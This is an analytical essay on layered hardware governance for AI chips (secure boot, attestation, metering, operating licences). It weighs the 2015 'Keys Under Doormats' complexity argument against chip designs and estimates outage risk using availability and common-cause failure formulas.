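# Complexity and Availability Risks of Layered Hardware Governance for AI Compute

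## What a governance stack on an AI chip contains

Hardware governance of AI compute means enforcing or checking rules about artificial intelligence through the chips that do the computing. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors, which very few companies make. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but export rules mostly apply at the point of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 chips in a local data center to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Hardware governance would build controls into the chip so that they still apply after it is sold.

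A control that can stop a smuggled chip might also stop a lawful one by mistake, and the extra code and keys might give attackers new targets. Computer scientists raised the second worry in the 2015 report *Keys Under Doormats*, which examined built-in government access to encrypted data. How far either worry applies to AI chips depends on what the added parts are and what each needs to work.

### The four layers

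Four layers recur in designs for a governance stack: secure firmware, attestation, metering and operating licences. Secure firmware is the lowest layer, the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. It runs only if it carries a valid digital signature from the manufacturer, and it resists a return to older versions. Without it, an owner could load different software and remove every rule in the layers above. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity, firmware or state, which a regulator or customer can check remotely instead of relying only on the owner's word. Metering is a tamper-resistant count of the computation the chip has done. An operating licence is a signed digital permission that the chip checks before it runs, or before it runs at full speed. It differs from an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship the chip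 abroad.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) outlined a combination of this kind. Every high-performance data-center chip would have a hardened security module that stopped the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and current and it had a current licence, where the rules required one. CNAS distinguished licensing from verification, in which another party can check a user's claim about a workload, such as how much computation it took. Licensing is for cases such as when the owner acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or refuses to take part in a legally required verification.

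*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of licensing from a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues. Licensing in this sense has three components: a licence that sets how much work the chip may do, a meter that counts the work, and a throttling action that limits or removes the chip's abilities when no valid licence is present. Secure boot, the signature check on firmware at start-up, is already an extreme throttling action by this definition, because a chip whose firmware fails the check does not start.

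### From power-on to renewal

No manufacturer appears to sell a chip with all four layers. Nvidia's data-center chips have the first half of the sequence, up to attestation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a step-by-step design for the second half, meant to be delivered as a firmware update.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's chips, explains that the first code a chip runs when it powers on comes from a boot memory that nobody can alter after manufacture. This memory is part of the root of trust, the small hardware and code component that every later check relies on to be correct. Because the memory is permanent, attackers can't tamper with it, but an update can't fix a mistake in it either.

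The next layer is the signature check. On Nvidia's H100, a separate device authenticates the firmware memory before the processor may start from it, according to the product brief that Petrie quotes. The check depends on the manufacturer's signing key and on a ratchet, a stored number that can only increase and that sets the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Any signed release at or above that number will load, so a flawed release stays usable on a chip until someone installs a corrected version and advances the ratchet. After that, the operator can't return to the earlier version, even if the corrected one has faults of its own.

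The next step is attestation. The chip derives a pair of signing keys from a secret that the manufacturer fused into it and measurements of its firmware, which are in effect fingerprints of the code. A verifier, the party or server that checks the chip, first validates a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate. Two come from the chip and three from Nvidia's driver on the host machine. The verifier then fetches the signed report and compares its measurements with a list of reference values. Attestation therefore needs the fused secret, the certificates, a working driver and a current reference list. If the list were out of date, a chip with good new firmware would fail the comparison.

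From here on the sequence is a proposal. In Petrie's design the chip searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a small file signed by a regulator. The file counts as a valid licence only under four conditions:

- The device number in it matches the chip's own.
- Its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
- The allowance is a reasonable figure, for instance not a negative one.
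- The signature matches the regulator's public key.

If the file passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter. If no file passes, the chip returns an error and does no computation until a valid licence arrives. The regulator's public key is stored in firmware signed by the manufacturer, so the licence check is secure only if the manufacturer keeps its own signing key secure. The regulator must also protect the private key it uses to sign licences.

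The record of used licences has to survive a power cut and resist editing. Petrie suggests storing it in the one-time-writable fuses that can also hold the firmware ratchet, but guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. With a hundred spare bits, one bit per licence and a working life of five years, a chip could take a new licence about every eighteen days on average. If each licence allowed more use, the chip would need fewer of them, but a stolen chip could run for longer.

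A meter on the chip counts down the licensed allowance as the chip runs. O'Gara and colleagues list several things it could count, including arithmetic operations, memory transfers, traffic between chips and energy. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, they track time in use, and the design only needs to enable or disable a chip, without distinguishing between kinds of workload. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which is just under seven days of continuous running at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second. To detect tampering, the chip could compare several readings, and a mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the allowance. A faulty counter could then trigger the same penalty for an honest owner. A licence that ended on a set date would instead need a real-time clock, which O'Gara and colleagues say should correct for temperature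 and pressure and resist attempts to slow it down or speed it up.

When its licence runs out, the chip halts and looks for another, first in its own memory. Owners could store several licences and request them by something as simple as an email listing device numbers, so this version needs no live connection to a server, though it does need a regulator to respond to requests. Licensing can also draw on the attestation layer. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie would let the regulator require an attestation that a chip has used its old licences before granting it new ones.

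A later design moves the check from firmware into circuitry. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and each with its own usage allowance. The allowance is zero at power-on. A block generates a random number, the chip sends it to the authoriser, and the authoriser returns a signed licence valid only for that number. In the main version, a stored licence therefore doesn't work after a restart, and the chip depends on the authoriser's key, its signing service and some route between the chip and the authoriser. For a calculation about repeated random numbers, Petrie assumes a million chips and two licences per block per day. With a thousand blocks on each chip, that comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second.

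Petrie would make each licence last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. This amounts to a grace period, the time a chip keeps working after a renewal or check fails. A loss of power would end the grace period, because it resets the chip's allowance to zero.

### Reporting and restricting

Some hardware governance mechanisms produce information but cannot stop a chip. Location verification is the clearest example. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them. The result can show that a chip is not in China without revealing exactly where it is. Attestation and metering alone also only produce information. The December 2024 CNAS paper discusses location verification alongside two mechanisms that do act on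 the chip. One is licensing. The other limits high-bandwidth communication to a certain number of chips, so that a buyer could not join chips into a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

A reporting mechanism becomes a restricting one once something else depends on its report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, describes a proposal for "region locking", which would disable a chip's functions if nobody can verify its location. Nvidia already sells chips with a milder version. They offer a trusted execution environment, a processor area meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. In the set-up that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes, the chip releases the session keys for this mode only after its attestation succeeds, so a failed attestation holds up the protected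 job, though not necessarily other work. A report can also lead people to stop a chip's work. Slow replies leave a chip's location uncertain, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could then assume the worst. They also list false positives, which would cause needless disruption, among the open research questions.

When a system cannot complete a check, a fail-closed design stops or restricts the chip, which risks stopping lawful users. In Petrie's firmware design, for example, a chip without a valid licence does no work. A fail-open design lets the chip run, which risks letting a violator through. For example, a chip that misses a location ping might keep running while the server logs the gap.

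Restrictions also vary in severity. Throttling ordinarily means limiting a chip's speed or functions without switching it off, though the "throttling action" in the three-part definition also includes a complete stop. In the RAND licensing scheme, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1% of its performance, which for a busy data center is hardly better than zero. Bricking means leaving a device unusable until someone physically repairs or replaces it. A chip would brick itself if it responded to suspected tampering by blowing the fuses that hold its calibration data, which is one of the options O'Gara and colleagues list.

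The attack surface of a system is all the interfaces and code through which an attacker could try to affect it. A channel that carries licences into a chip adds to it, and so does monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the more of a chip's resources a monitor can reach, the larger the surface, so a monitor that reads only performance counters exposes less than one that inspects an application's memory. Privileged code is code with enough authority over a machine that a fault in it can stop or take over the whole machine, such as a graphics driver that runs in the core of the operating system. The enforcing part of a governance stack has to be privileged, since code that cannot halt a chip cannot enforce a licence on it. Petrie (2025) accepts this and makes it a security goal that nobody should be able to use the blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter computations.

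If a chip will not run without current firmware, its owner has to install security patches, which CNAS counts as a benefit of the security module. Owners who would otherwise patch late or never would have fewer known vulnerabilities. But the same rule puts many machines on the same code and exposes them to common-cause failure, in which one fault disables many units at once because they share code, keys, clocks or servers. Petrie lists an extreme example: if someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips would be permanently disabled. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places.

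### What ships today and what is still research

Nvidia sells both secure boot and attestation, and CNAS points to similar technology elsewhere, such as Google's remote checks on whether chips in its data centers have been compromised. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent for licensing. It unlocks certain functions of a processor after the customer buys a licence, but a chip that halts when its permission lapses would go much further. For metering, today's chips have performance counters that track much of what a regulator might want to measure, but engineers built them for debugging, and users can control and reset them.

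Ansari's April 2026 survey grades these mechanisms on a four-step scale based on technology readiness levels, a standard nine-point measure of maturity. "Currently deployable" mechanisms (levels 7 to 9) exist as functional prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" ones (4 to 6) need engineering work but no fundamental research. Those graded "requires R&D" (2 to 3) are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are at level 1.

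| Part of the stack | What exists commercially | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Secure firmware | Secure boot and rollback protection on the H100 | Not graded separately |
| Attestation built on commercial trusted execution environments | Available on Nvidia chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access to the chip | None | Requires R&D |
| Location checks by software | The H100 has suitable hardware | Near-term |
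| On-chip metering | Performance counters that users can reset | Requires R&D |
| Hardware off-switches | None | Requires R&D |
| Hardware-enforced licensing | Feature unlocking only | Requires R&D |

Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The survey says, citing a 2024 source, that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet cover work spread over several of them, but this is already out of date. The August 2026 benchmarking paper on Blackwell, a newer Nvidia generation, describes encrypted links between the GPUs of one system. Protecting training runs that span thousands of chips would require more than this.

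The parts in the table that already ship mostly report, or act only at start-up. Those that could halt a chip mid-computation have no working prototypes on Ansari's scale, so there is no failure record from which to estimate their outage risk.

Their designers expected faster progress if industry took up the work. In 2024 Petrie roughly estimated three months for a firmware proof of concept and six for a more robust version. CNAS estimated that its fuller architecture would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years of involved effort, and attributed most of the difficulty to physical security. These estimates assumed that the firms would do the work, so the lack of a prototype two years later does not show that they were wrong.

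The size of the finished parts is also unclear, which matters for complexity. Petrie (2025) budgets about 40,000 transistors for each security block, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add the protections against physical attack found in smartcards and payment terminals.

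## The 2015 complexity argument and how far it applies to AI chips

In October 2014 the director of the FBI, James Comey, asked technology companies to design their products so that police with a court order could access encrypted data. The British prime minister, David Cameron, made a similar demand in January 2015. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists replied that July in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They called this kind of built-in access "exceptional access" and advised legislators to reject it unless someone produced a concrete design that answered their questions.

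"Keys Under Doormats" describes three general problems with giving law enforcement exceptional access to encrypted data, only one of which is complexity. Exceptional access would reverse forward secrecy, the practice of deleting keys right after use so that a later theft exposes no earlier messages. It would make systems more complex. It would also gather valuable keys in a few places, which would attract attackers. These objections apply to AI chips to very different degrees, so an argument that is sound against police access to phones may be weak against a licence check on a processor.

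### The premises

The complexity argument starts from the general claim that every new feature can interact with others to create vulnerabilities. Abelson and colleagues support it with the 2013 testimony of a former head of research at the National Security Agency (NSA), who said that as software grows more complex it will contain more flaws and that adversaries will exploit them. They add that exceptional access would require hundreds of thousands of developers around the world to deploy and test new features. They also argue that police would mostly use these features in secret, which makes security testing harder and less effective.

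The body of the report adds that a door lock can be a simple device because its job is simple, whereas a system that must keep data secret from everyone, yet open it quickly to many police forces in many countries, has nearly contradictory requirements. Abelson and colleagues expect such systems to be brittle. A governance stack has a milder form of this conflict, because it should reliably stop chips that break the rules without ever stopping chips that comply.

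The 2015 argument's main example is TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. About two-thirds of websites used one implementation, OpenSSL. The Heartbleed bug, a missing bounds check in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of websites open to data theft. Heartbleed was a simple mistake in one piece of code, so it is better evidence that security code is hard to write than that features interact. Another TLS example fits the premise about interacting features more closely. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, and web software came to support deliberately weakened versions. Website operators were reluctant to drop old protocols and lose customers with old software, so the weak versions were still causing vulnerabilities in 2015, long after the policy had ended.

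That history is worrying for hardware governance because silicon is harder to change than web software. Abelson and colleagues warn, in discussing phones that would not start without a valid key, that fixing security faults in deployed hardware is expensive and often infeasible. Regulators could repeal a licensing rule quickly, but a check built into a chip's circuitry would stay there until the owner scrapped the chip.

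Abelson and colleagues also concede that the power grid, the financial system and much else run reliably on complex software. They give no estimate of how many flaws a given amount of complexity produces, and they base their case on expert judgement and what had happened to earlier systems.

### The 1997 study

Eleven of the 2015 paper's fifteen authors had already made a large part of the argument in 1997. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) used "key recovery" as a general name for schemes that guarantee a government access to encrypted data. It found complexity in the products, where very small changes to a cryptographic design frequently introduce fatal flaws, and where the recovery function was often harder to build than the encryption itself.

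Abelson and colleagues found more complexity in the institutions. There were over 800 encryption products worldwide and over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. For each request, a recovery center would have to authenticate the officer, the court order and the target, check the dates, recover the key, send it securely and keep an audit trail. US rules allowed two hours for this, at any time of day. Abelson and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how to build a secure system of that size. They also reported that most of the schemes proposed so far had turned out to have weaknesses. Their 2015 summary of the same study changed "most" to "all openly proposed" schemes.

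Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) clarified in a second edition that their criticism was aimed at the government's demands for covert, universal and very fast access, which raised the risk. They wrote that small key-recovery systems are not difficult to build and that many organisations already had something similar. They also pointed out that a prototype that recovers keys on an authorised request solves only the easier problem, since the hard part is making sure that nobody else can get the data. Similarly, showing that a prototype chip runs with a valid licence and halts without one would not show whether an outsider could make a licensed chip halt.

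### Clipper, Athens and the 2024 telecom intrusions

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper Chip, a tamper-resistant encryption chip designed by the NSA. With every encrypted conversation, the chip sent an access field containing the conversation's key, encrypted so that only the government could recover it. To stop users from leaving the field out, a receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had checked the field. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) describes testing this check as a young researcher at AT&T, on a sample device from the NSA. By April 1994 he had found that the check was too weak to stop a user from talking normally to other Clipper devices with the chip's strong encryption while evading government wiretaps.

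This flaw let users escape the control but did not expose anybody's conversation to a stranger. It is therefore evidence that a mandated control can fail to constrain users, and only indirect evidence that such controls create vulnerabilities for attackers. It closely parallels chip governance in one respect, because the person who could exploit the flaw owned the device. The standards agency NIST (1994) replied that the technology had met its basic design objective, and that government researchers had accepted from the start that a user could nullify the access feature with substantial time and trouble. That may have been a fair answer for telephones, but a smuggler with thousands of AI chips would have much more reason to take the trouble.

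The Greek wiretapping case is better evidence about interactions. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs it from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. Vodafone Greece ran its mobile network on Ericsson switches. Ericsson's system for lawful wiretaps had two parts: a subsystem inside the switch that copied calls, and a management program in which staff entered each authorised tap. An audit could find unauthorised taps by comparing those entries with the taps active in the switch. Vodafone had not bought the wiretap option, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying subsystem without the management program.

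In August 2004 unknown intruders planted software that used this subsystem to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. They patched 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the switch and hid the changes from its operators. The taps were discovered only because the intruders updated their software in January 2005 and the update interfered with text messages. According to the timeline in *The Athens Affair*, the software was in place for about seven months, although Abelson and colleagues say ten.

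Ericsson had designed the two parts to work together, but the upgrade separated them and left Vodafone with a tapping function that it had not asked for and could not audit. The same could happen with a governance stack if a manufacturer put licensing code into a common firmware release for all its chips. Owners who needed no licence would also receive the code, probably without the tools or staff to monitor it.

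Complexity was only part of the cause in Athens, where the intruders also had rare expertise and may have had inside help. Spinellis noted at the time that Blaze saw the case as evidence that interception interfaces become inviting targets. He reported that Steven Bellovin, another 2015 signatory, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure. Both views fit the warning about concentrated targets at least as well as the one about complexity.

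Abelson and colleagues cite other cases from telecommunications. The NSA once tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping mandates and found security problems in every one submitted. This is the closest thing to a survey in their report. But the report does not give the number of switches, the severity of the problems or any results for switches without a wiretap function, so readers can't tell how much the mandate contributed to the problems. At Telecom Italia, insiders apparently abused their access to enable the tapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006.

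The 2024 intrusions into American telephone companies, known as Salt Typhoon, fit the complexity argument least well. In November 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several companies and copied data, including information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the intruders gained access to the systems that companies use for court-ordered tracking. Neither account shows that they got in through those systems. In December officials said they thought the hackers' aims went beyond the surveillance programs, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. The intrusions show that intercept data attracts capable attackers, but they are not evidence that an interaction between features created a flaw.

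### Counting the interactions

If features interact, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. A set of *n* mechanisms contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2^*n* − *n* − 1 combinations of two or more (all subsets except the empty one and the *n* single mechanisms). The four layers of a governance stack therefore form 11 combinations, made up of 6 pairs, 4 groups of three and the full set. Adding location verification, a limit on links between chips and a trusted execution environment brings the total to seven mechanisms, with 21 pairs and 120 combinations.

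For the four layers, the published designs already suggest what an examiner would look at in each pair.

| Pair | What an examiner would check |
|---|---|
| Secure firmware and attestation | Whether the list of reference values includes each new firmware version in time |
| Secure firmware and metering | Whether a firmware fault or update can corrupt the count |
| Secure firmware and licences | Whether the regulator's public key, which sits in the firmware, survives every update |
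| Attestation and metering | Whether a signed usage report reflects what the meter counted |
| Attestation and licences | Whether a failed attestation can block a renewal |
| Metering and licences | Whether a miscount can end a licence early |

Combinations of three or more mechanisms can fail in ways that no pair would. Suppose a manufacturer issues an urgent security patch and advances the ratchet, so that owners cannot return to the old version. The list of reference values is a week behind, so patched chips fail attestation. Their meters keep running down, and the regulator refuses to renew their licences without an attestation. Lawful chips then halt even though every mechanism has followed its specification. This example is hypothetical, but researchers in other areas of computer security have proved that sound mechanisms can fail when combined.

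The count measures how much there is to examine but does not predict the number of bugs. An examiner can usually dismiss a pair of mechanisms quickly if they share no key, memory, clock or code and neither uses the other's output, while another pair might contain several flaws. The formula also leaves out timing, such as a licence that expires during a firmware update. The total depends on what counts as a mechanism, so counting the meter's clock separately raises the number of combinations from 11 to 26 without any change to the chip.

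The figure of 11 is too low in one way, because it leaves out interactions with the rest of the processor. If a chip already had 50 features, adding four would create 206 new pairs, 200 of them between a new feature and an old one. The 50 is arbitrary, but pairs between new and old features will be the majority for any chip with more than a handful of existing features. Designers can reduce the number of interactions they need to check by isolating the new features. They can isolate a mechanism that only reports fairly thoroughly, but one that halts the chip must be able to interrupt its normal operation, so some of that mechanism's interactions will always need checking.

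### Each premise on an AI chip

The premise about interactions therefore applies to AI chips, though on a smaller scale than in the 2015 case and with worse consequences for mistakes built into the silicon. Interactions also affect maintenance. Abelson and colleagues observe that systems which must satisfy an outside constraint, such as flight control software, evolve more slowly and at greater cost. A manufacturer that had to recheck licensing, metering and attestation for every firmware release would either ship security fixes later or review them less thoroughly.

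The premise about developers mostly does not apply to AI chips, because a handful of companies design the leading ones and each controls its own firmware. Abelson and colleagues make a similar allowance for telephone networks. They call the surveillance systems in those networks far less complex than exceptional access would be, because telephone companies run similar equipment and are probably better able to deal with any flaws that new features bring. But the Greek compromise and the faults that the NSA found in every switch occurred in this simpler setting. Having few developers makes flaws easier to find and fix, but the telecom record suggests that it does not prevent them.

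The institutions would probably be simpler as well. The concern in the 1997 study was thousands of police agencies making urgent requests, whereas a licensing scheme might have only one or a few regulators and could issue permissions in advance. The number of transactions could still be large, since Petrie's off-switch design needs billions of signatures a day. These identical, automated transactions are easier to secure than judgements about whether a court order is genuine, but a fault in the signing service would affect every chip that depended on it.

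The premise about secrecy is even weaker for AI chips. Police want access that a suspect does not notice, so the access mechanism must hide its operation. A licence check can be completely open. Owners can know when the licence expires, practise renewals on spare machines and report faults, and independent researchers can publish what they find. But regulators would have to choose this openness, and they may be tempted not to. The NSA kept the details of Clipper's access field classified, and it was an outsider with a sample device who showed that its check was too weak.

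Testing in the open should also expose the causes of outages sooner than it exposes weaknesses in enforcement. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues described the vigilance of the key's owner as the first line of defense against misuse, and objected that covert access would remove it. With an open licence check, a lawful owner keeps that vigilance and has every reason to complain about a fault that stops chips. But a smuggler, who has physical possession of the hardware, would keep quiet about a fault that lets chips run without permission.

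In their 2015 report, Abelson and colleagues compare exceptional access to a rule that every airplane must be controllable from the ground. They say ground control would be useful in a hijacking but would add so much complexity and risk that nobody takes the idea seriously. The comparison suits chips better than encryption because an off-switch is also a remote control over someone else's machine. However, it exaggerates the harm from an error unless the chip's work is safety-critical, because halting a processor does not by itself endanger lives.

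### Signing keys as targets

The loss of forward secrecy, one of the two problems that are not about complexity, hardly arises here because a licence key signs permissions and does not decrypt data. The other problem, the creation of concentrated targets, does apply, probably with more force than any premise of the complexity argument.

How much a thief would gain depends on the type of key. In their 1998 edition, Abelson and colleagues compared a key recovery agent with a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity behind a public key. Someone who steals the authority's secret key can forge certificates, while someone who steals the recovery agent's secrets may be able to read every user's data. A licence-signing key is like the certification authority's key, in that a thief could forge licences for smuggled chips but could not use it to unlock customers' data.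 The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is more dangerous, because whoever holds it can write code that chips will accept. That risk already exists on chips with secure boot, but licensing would give smugglers a reason to steal the key.

Much of the danger to lawful owners would come from the regulator's response to a stolen key. Abelson and colleagues ask what would happen "when (not if)" critical secrets leaked. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so replacing a stolen private key means updating every chip. If the regulator withdrew the old key at once, chips that had not yet received the update could not renew their licences. If it allowed a changeover period, the thief's forged licences would keep working until that period ended.

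The 2015 report argues that police demands for rapid access would rule out the normal protections for very valuable keys, keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders. A regulator that issued licences days or weeks ahead, as the firmware design allows, could use both protections. In the off-switch design, the key would be hard to keep offline because the signing service must answer chips continuously.

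Simplicity conflicts with robustness here, as Abelson and colleagues had noticed by 1998. The simplest designs are the easiest to verify, but they tend to have the worst failures, often because everything depends on one key. Reducing a governance stack to one key and one signing service to answer the complexity objection would strengthen the objection about targets.

### Security features that add code

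Every security feature adds some complexity, and some are worth it, so the slogan that complexity is the enemy of security is too strong if taken literally. Secure boot adds a signature check, a key and a ratchet, but it stops an attacker from replacing a chip's firmware with unsigned code, and few specialists would remove it to make the chip simpler. Abelson and colleagues do not take the slogan literally either, since they want developers to adopt forward secrecy and authenticated encryption, which detects tampering as well as hiding a message. Both require more than basic encryption does. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues wrote that forward secrecy simplifies the design and analysis of secure systems, because keys that no longer exist need no protection.

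Anyone arguing from complexity must therefore compare the chip that manufacturers sell today with the same chip plus the new mechanism. They must show that the mechanism opens more ways to attack or disable the chip than it closes, and identify who could use the new ones. To oppose a governance stack on security grounds, they need flaws that let a stranger stop or take over a lawful chip, which are security holes in the ordinary sense. A flaw that helps only owners who want to evade the rules is not enough, because it weakens the regulation rather than the security of lawful chips.

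On this test the argument is weak against secure firmware and attestation. Both already ship, and they protect the owner from attackers as well as serving a regulator. The argument is much stronger against metering and operating licences, because it is hard to name an attack on a lawful owner that either would prevent. They might discourage theft, since a stolen chip would lose its value when its licence ran out. CNAS's proposal would also force owners to install patches, but a rule in the secure firmware could do that without a licence. Licensing and metering would therefore add risk for the lawful owner and remove very little, so the case for them has to rest on what they achieve for export control or AI safety.

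Published chip designs are easier to evaluate than exceptional access was in 2015. Abelson and colleagues complained that law enforcement had never stated its requirements in enough detail for experts to analyse, while Petrie's papers specify what a licence contains and how a chip checks it. Several of the report's closing questions remain unanswered for chips, including how anyone would test prototypes, whether the details would be open to public review, who would be liable for a faulty mechanism and under what conditions the program would end. The same list of questions also warns that review can be slow. Researchers published the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, a short procedure by which two computers confirm each other's identity, in 1978, and Gavin Lowe found a security flaw in it in 1995. A chip could easily reach the end of its life before anyone found a flaw of that kind in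 the licensing protocol built into its circuitry.

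## Reliability calculations for compute that must pass governance checks

The computer scientists who opposed police access to encrypted data in 2015 expected the added mechanisms to fail, but did not estimate how often. Standard reliability formulas convert a failure rate and a repair time into hours of lost work. Nobody has measured either input for a governance stack, so any calculation must use assumed values. The formulas still show which inputs matter most, and the results can be compared with failure rates published by operators of large AI clusters.

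### Availability of a chain of checks

Availability is the share of time for which a system works. Suppose a component runs for an average of MTBF hours before it fails (the mean time between failures) and then takes an average of MTTR hours to return to service (the mean time to repair). Over *n* cycles of failure and repair it works for *n* × MTBF hours out of *n* × (MTBF + MTTR), so its availability is

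*A* = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) applies this formula to Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. A node (one server with its GPUs) ran for 67 hours between errors and took 0.3 hours to return to service. Its availability was therefore 67/67.3, or about 99.5%, which means roughly seven minutes of downtime a day. The estimate is deliberately conservative about failures because it counts every GPU error as the loss of a node.

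When several checks must all pass, the chip works only while every one of them works. If the checks fail independently, their combined availability is the product of their separate availabilities, according to the Norwegian technical university NTNU. Four fail-closed checks that are each available 99.99% of the time have a combined availability of 0.9999^4, or 99.96%. One such check causes 53 minutes of downtime a year, and four cause about 3.5 hours. A Delta node is already down about 44 hours a year, so the four checks would add 8% to its downtime.

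This calculation fits checks that must work continuously, such as a meter. It overstates the harm from a licence server that a chip contacts once a month, since an hour's outage would not stop a chip with a week left on its licence.

Many reliability calculations also assume a constant failure rate, meaning that a component's age does not affect its chance of failing. NASA's *Inherent Availability and Reliability with Constant Failure and Repair Rates* recommends this assumption when failures come mainly from random outside stresses. The assumption may fit governance code badly, because a software bug can appear on a particular date, or on every chip within minutes of an update.

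### Faults that chips share

The four checks on a chip would not be independent, since they would share firmware, keys and perhaps a clock. If each fault took down all four checks at once, their outages would overlap and the chip would lose 53 minutes a year instead of 3.5 hours. Assuming independence therefore overstates downtime for a single chip, but it is optimistic when an operator relies on other chips as a backup, because a shared fault could take those down too.

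Suppose a company has two data centers, either of which can do the work, and a governance check is down 0.01% of the time at each. If the checks fail independently, both are down for 0.01% of 0.01% of the time, or about a third of a second a year. This estimate is far too optimistic if both data centers run the same firmware or depend on the same licence server.

Engineers usually model such common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from events that disable the whole group. If each site is down for a fraction *U* of the time, and shared and separate faults take equally long to repair, both sites are down at the same time for a fraction of about β*U* + ((1 − β)*U*)². When *U* is 0.01%, the result depends almost entirely on β.

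| Shared fraction of faults (β) | Time per year with both sites down |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 seconds |
| 1% | 32 seconds |
| 5% | 2.6 minutes |
| 20% | 11 minutes |
| 50% | 26 minutes |
| 100% | 53 minutes |

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on simultaneous failures, puts generic beta factors at about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. A beta factor is the fraction of a component's failures that have a cause shared with other components. The paper treats 5% as realistic, 20% as the value for poorly separated equipment and 50% as a stress case. The fraction rises when components share their environment, design or maintenance, and AI chips under one governance stack would share at least the last two.

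A common-cause failure needs a cause and something that couples the components to it, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of nuclear plant controls. In a governance stack, the cause might be a bug in the date calculation, and the coupling would be the identical firmware on every chip. A manufacturer can weaken the coupling without finding the bug, for instance by updating a few machines at a time.

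The usual range for β may be much too low for a design with a single licence issuer. Suppose each chip falsely locks itself about once in a million days, and a fault at the issuer stops every chip once in ten years. Over a million days of operation, a chip would then stop about once because of its own fault and about 274 times because of the issuer. More than 99% of stoppages would come from the shared fault, so improving the chip's own circuitry would barely change the total.

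Good data on shared faults is scarce even in industries that study them closely. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally have a lot of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about how many components fail together. Individual and shared failures can be very different. Delta logged more than 63,000 GPU errors in 855 days, but none of them caused any of its eight system-wide outages. Three of the outages came from networks, two from file systems, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

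### Restarting a chip or replacing it

Repair time matters as much as failure frequency. Suppose each chip fails a governance check once a year. If a restart or software fix returns it to service in three hours, its availability is 99.97%, and a fleet of 16,384 chips has about six unavailable at any moment. If the failed check instead permanently disables the chip and a replacement takes five days, availability falls to 98.6% and about 221 chips are unavailable.

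These repair times come from *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a simulation study of training clusters. It assumes that software failures take three hours to repair and hardware failures take three or five days, but notes that the hardware figures may be too low for equipment in high demand. A firmware error that makes a chip lock itself could count as either kind of failure, depending on whether the chip's designers left a way to reverse the lock.

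Spare machines hide much of this difference as long as failures are isolated. According to a glossary from National Academies Press, once a spare replaces a failed component, the repair usually no longer affects system availability. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a language model trained on 480 GPUs, with four backup nodes for the 60 in use. After each hardware failure, the team swapped in a backup and restarted from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. On such a cluster, one bricked chip would require restarting the run and buying a new chip.

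A fault that bricked many chips at once would exhaust the spares. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, say that a job on tens of thousands of GPUs has too few spares to replace every machine in the job, so engineers must identify the faulty ones before resuming. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. At those rates, an update that bricked 5% of a fleet in one afternoon would create 1 to 2.5 months' worth of ordinary repairs.

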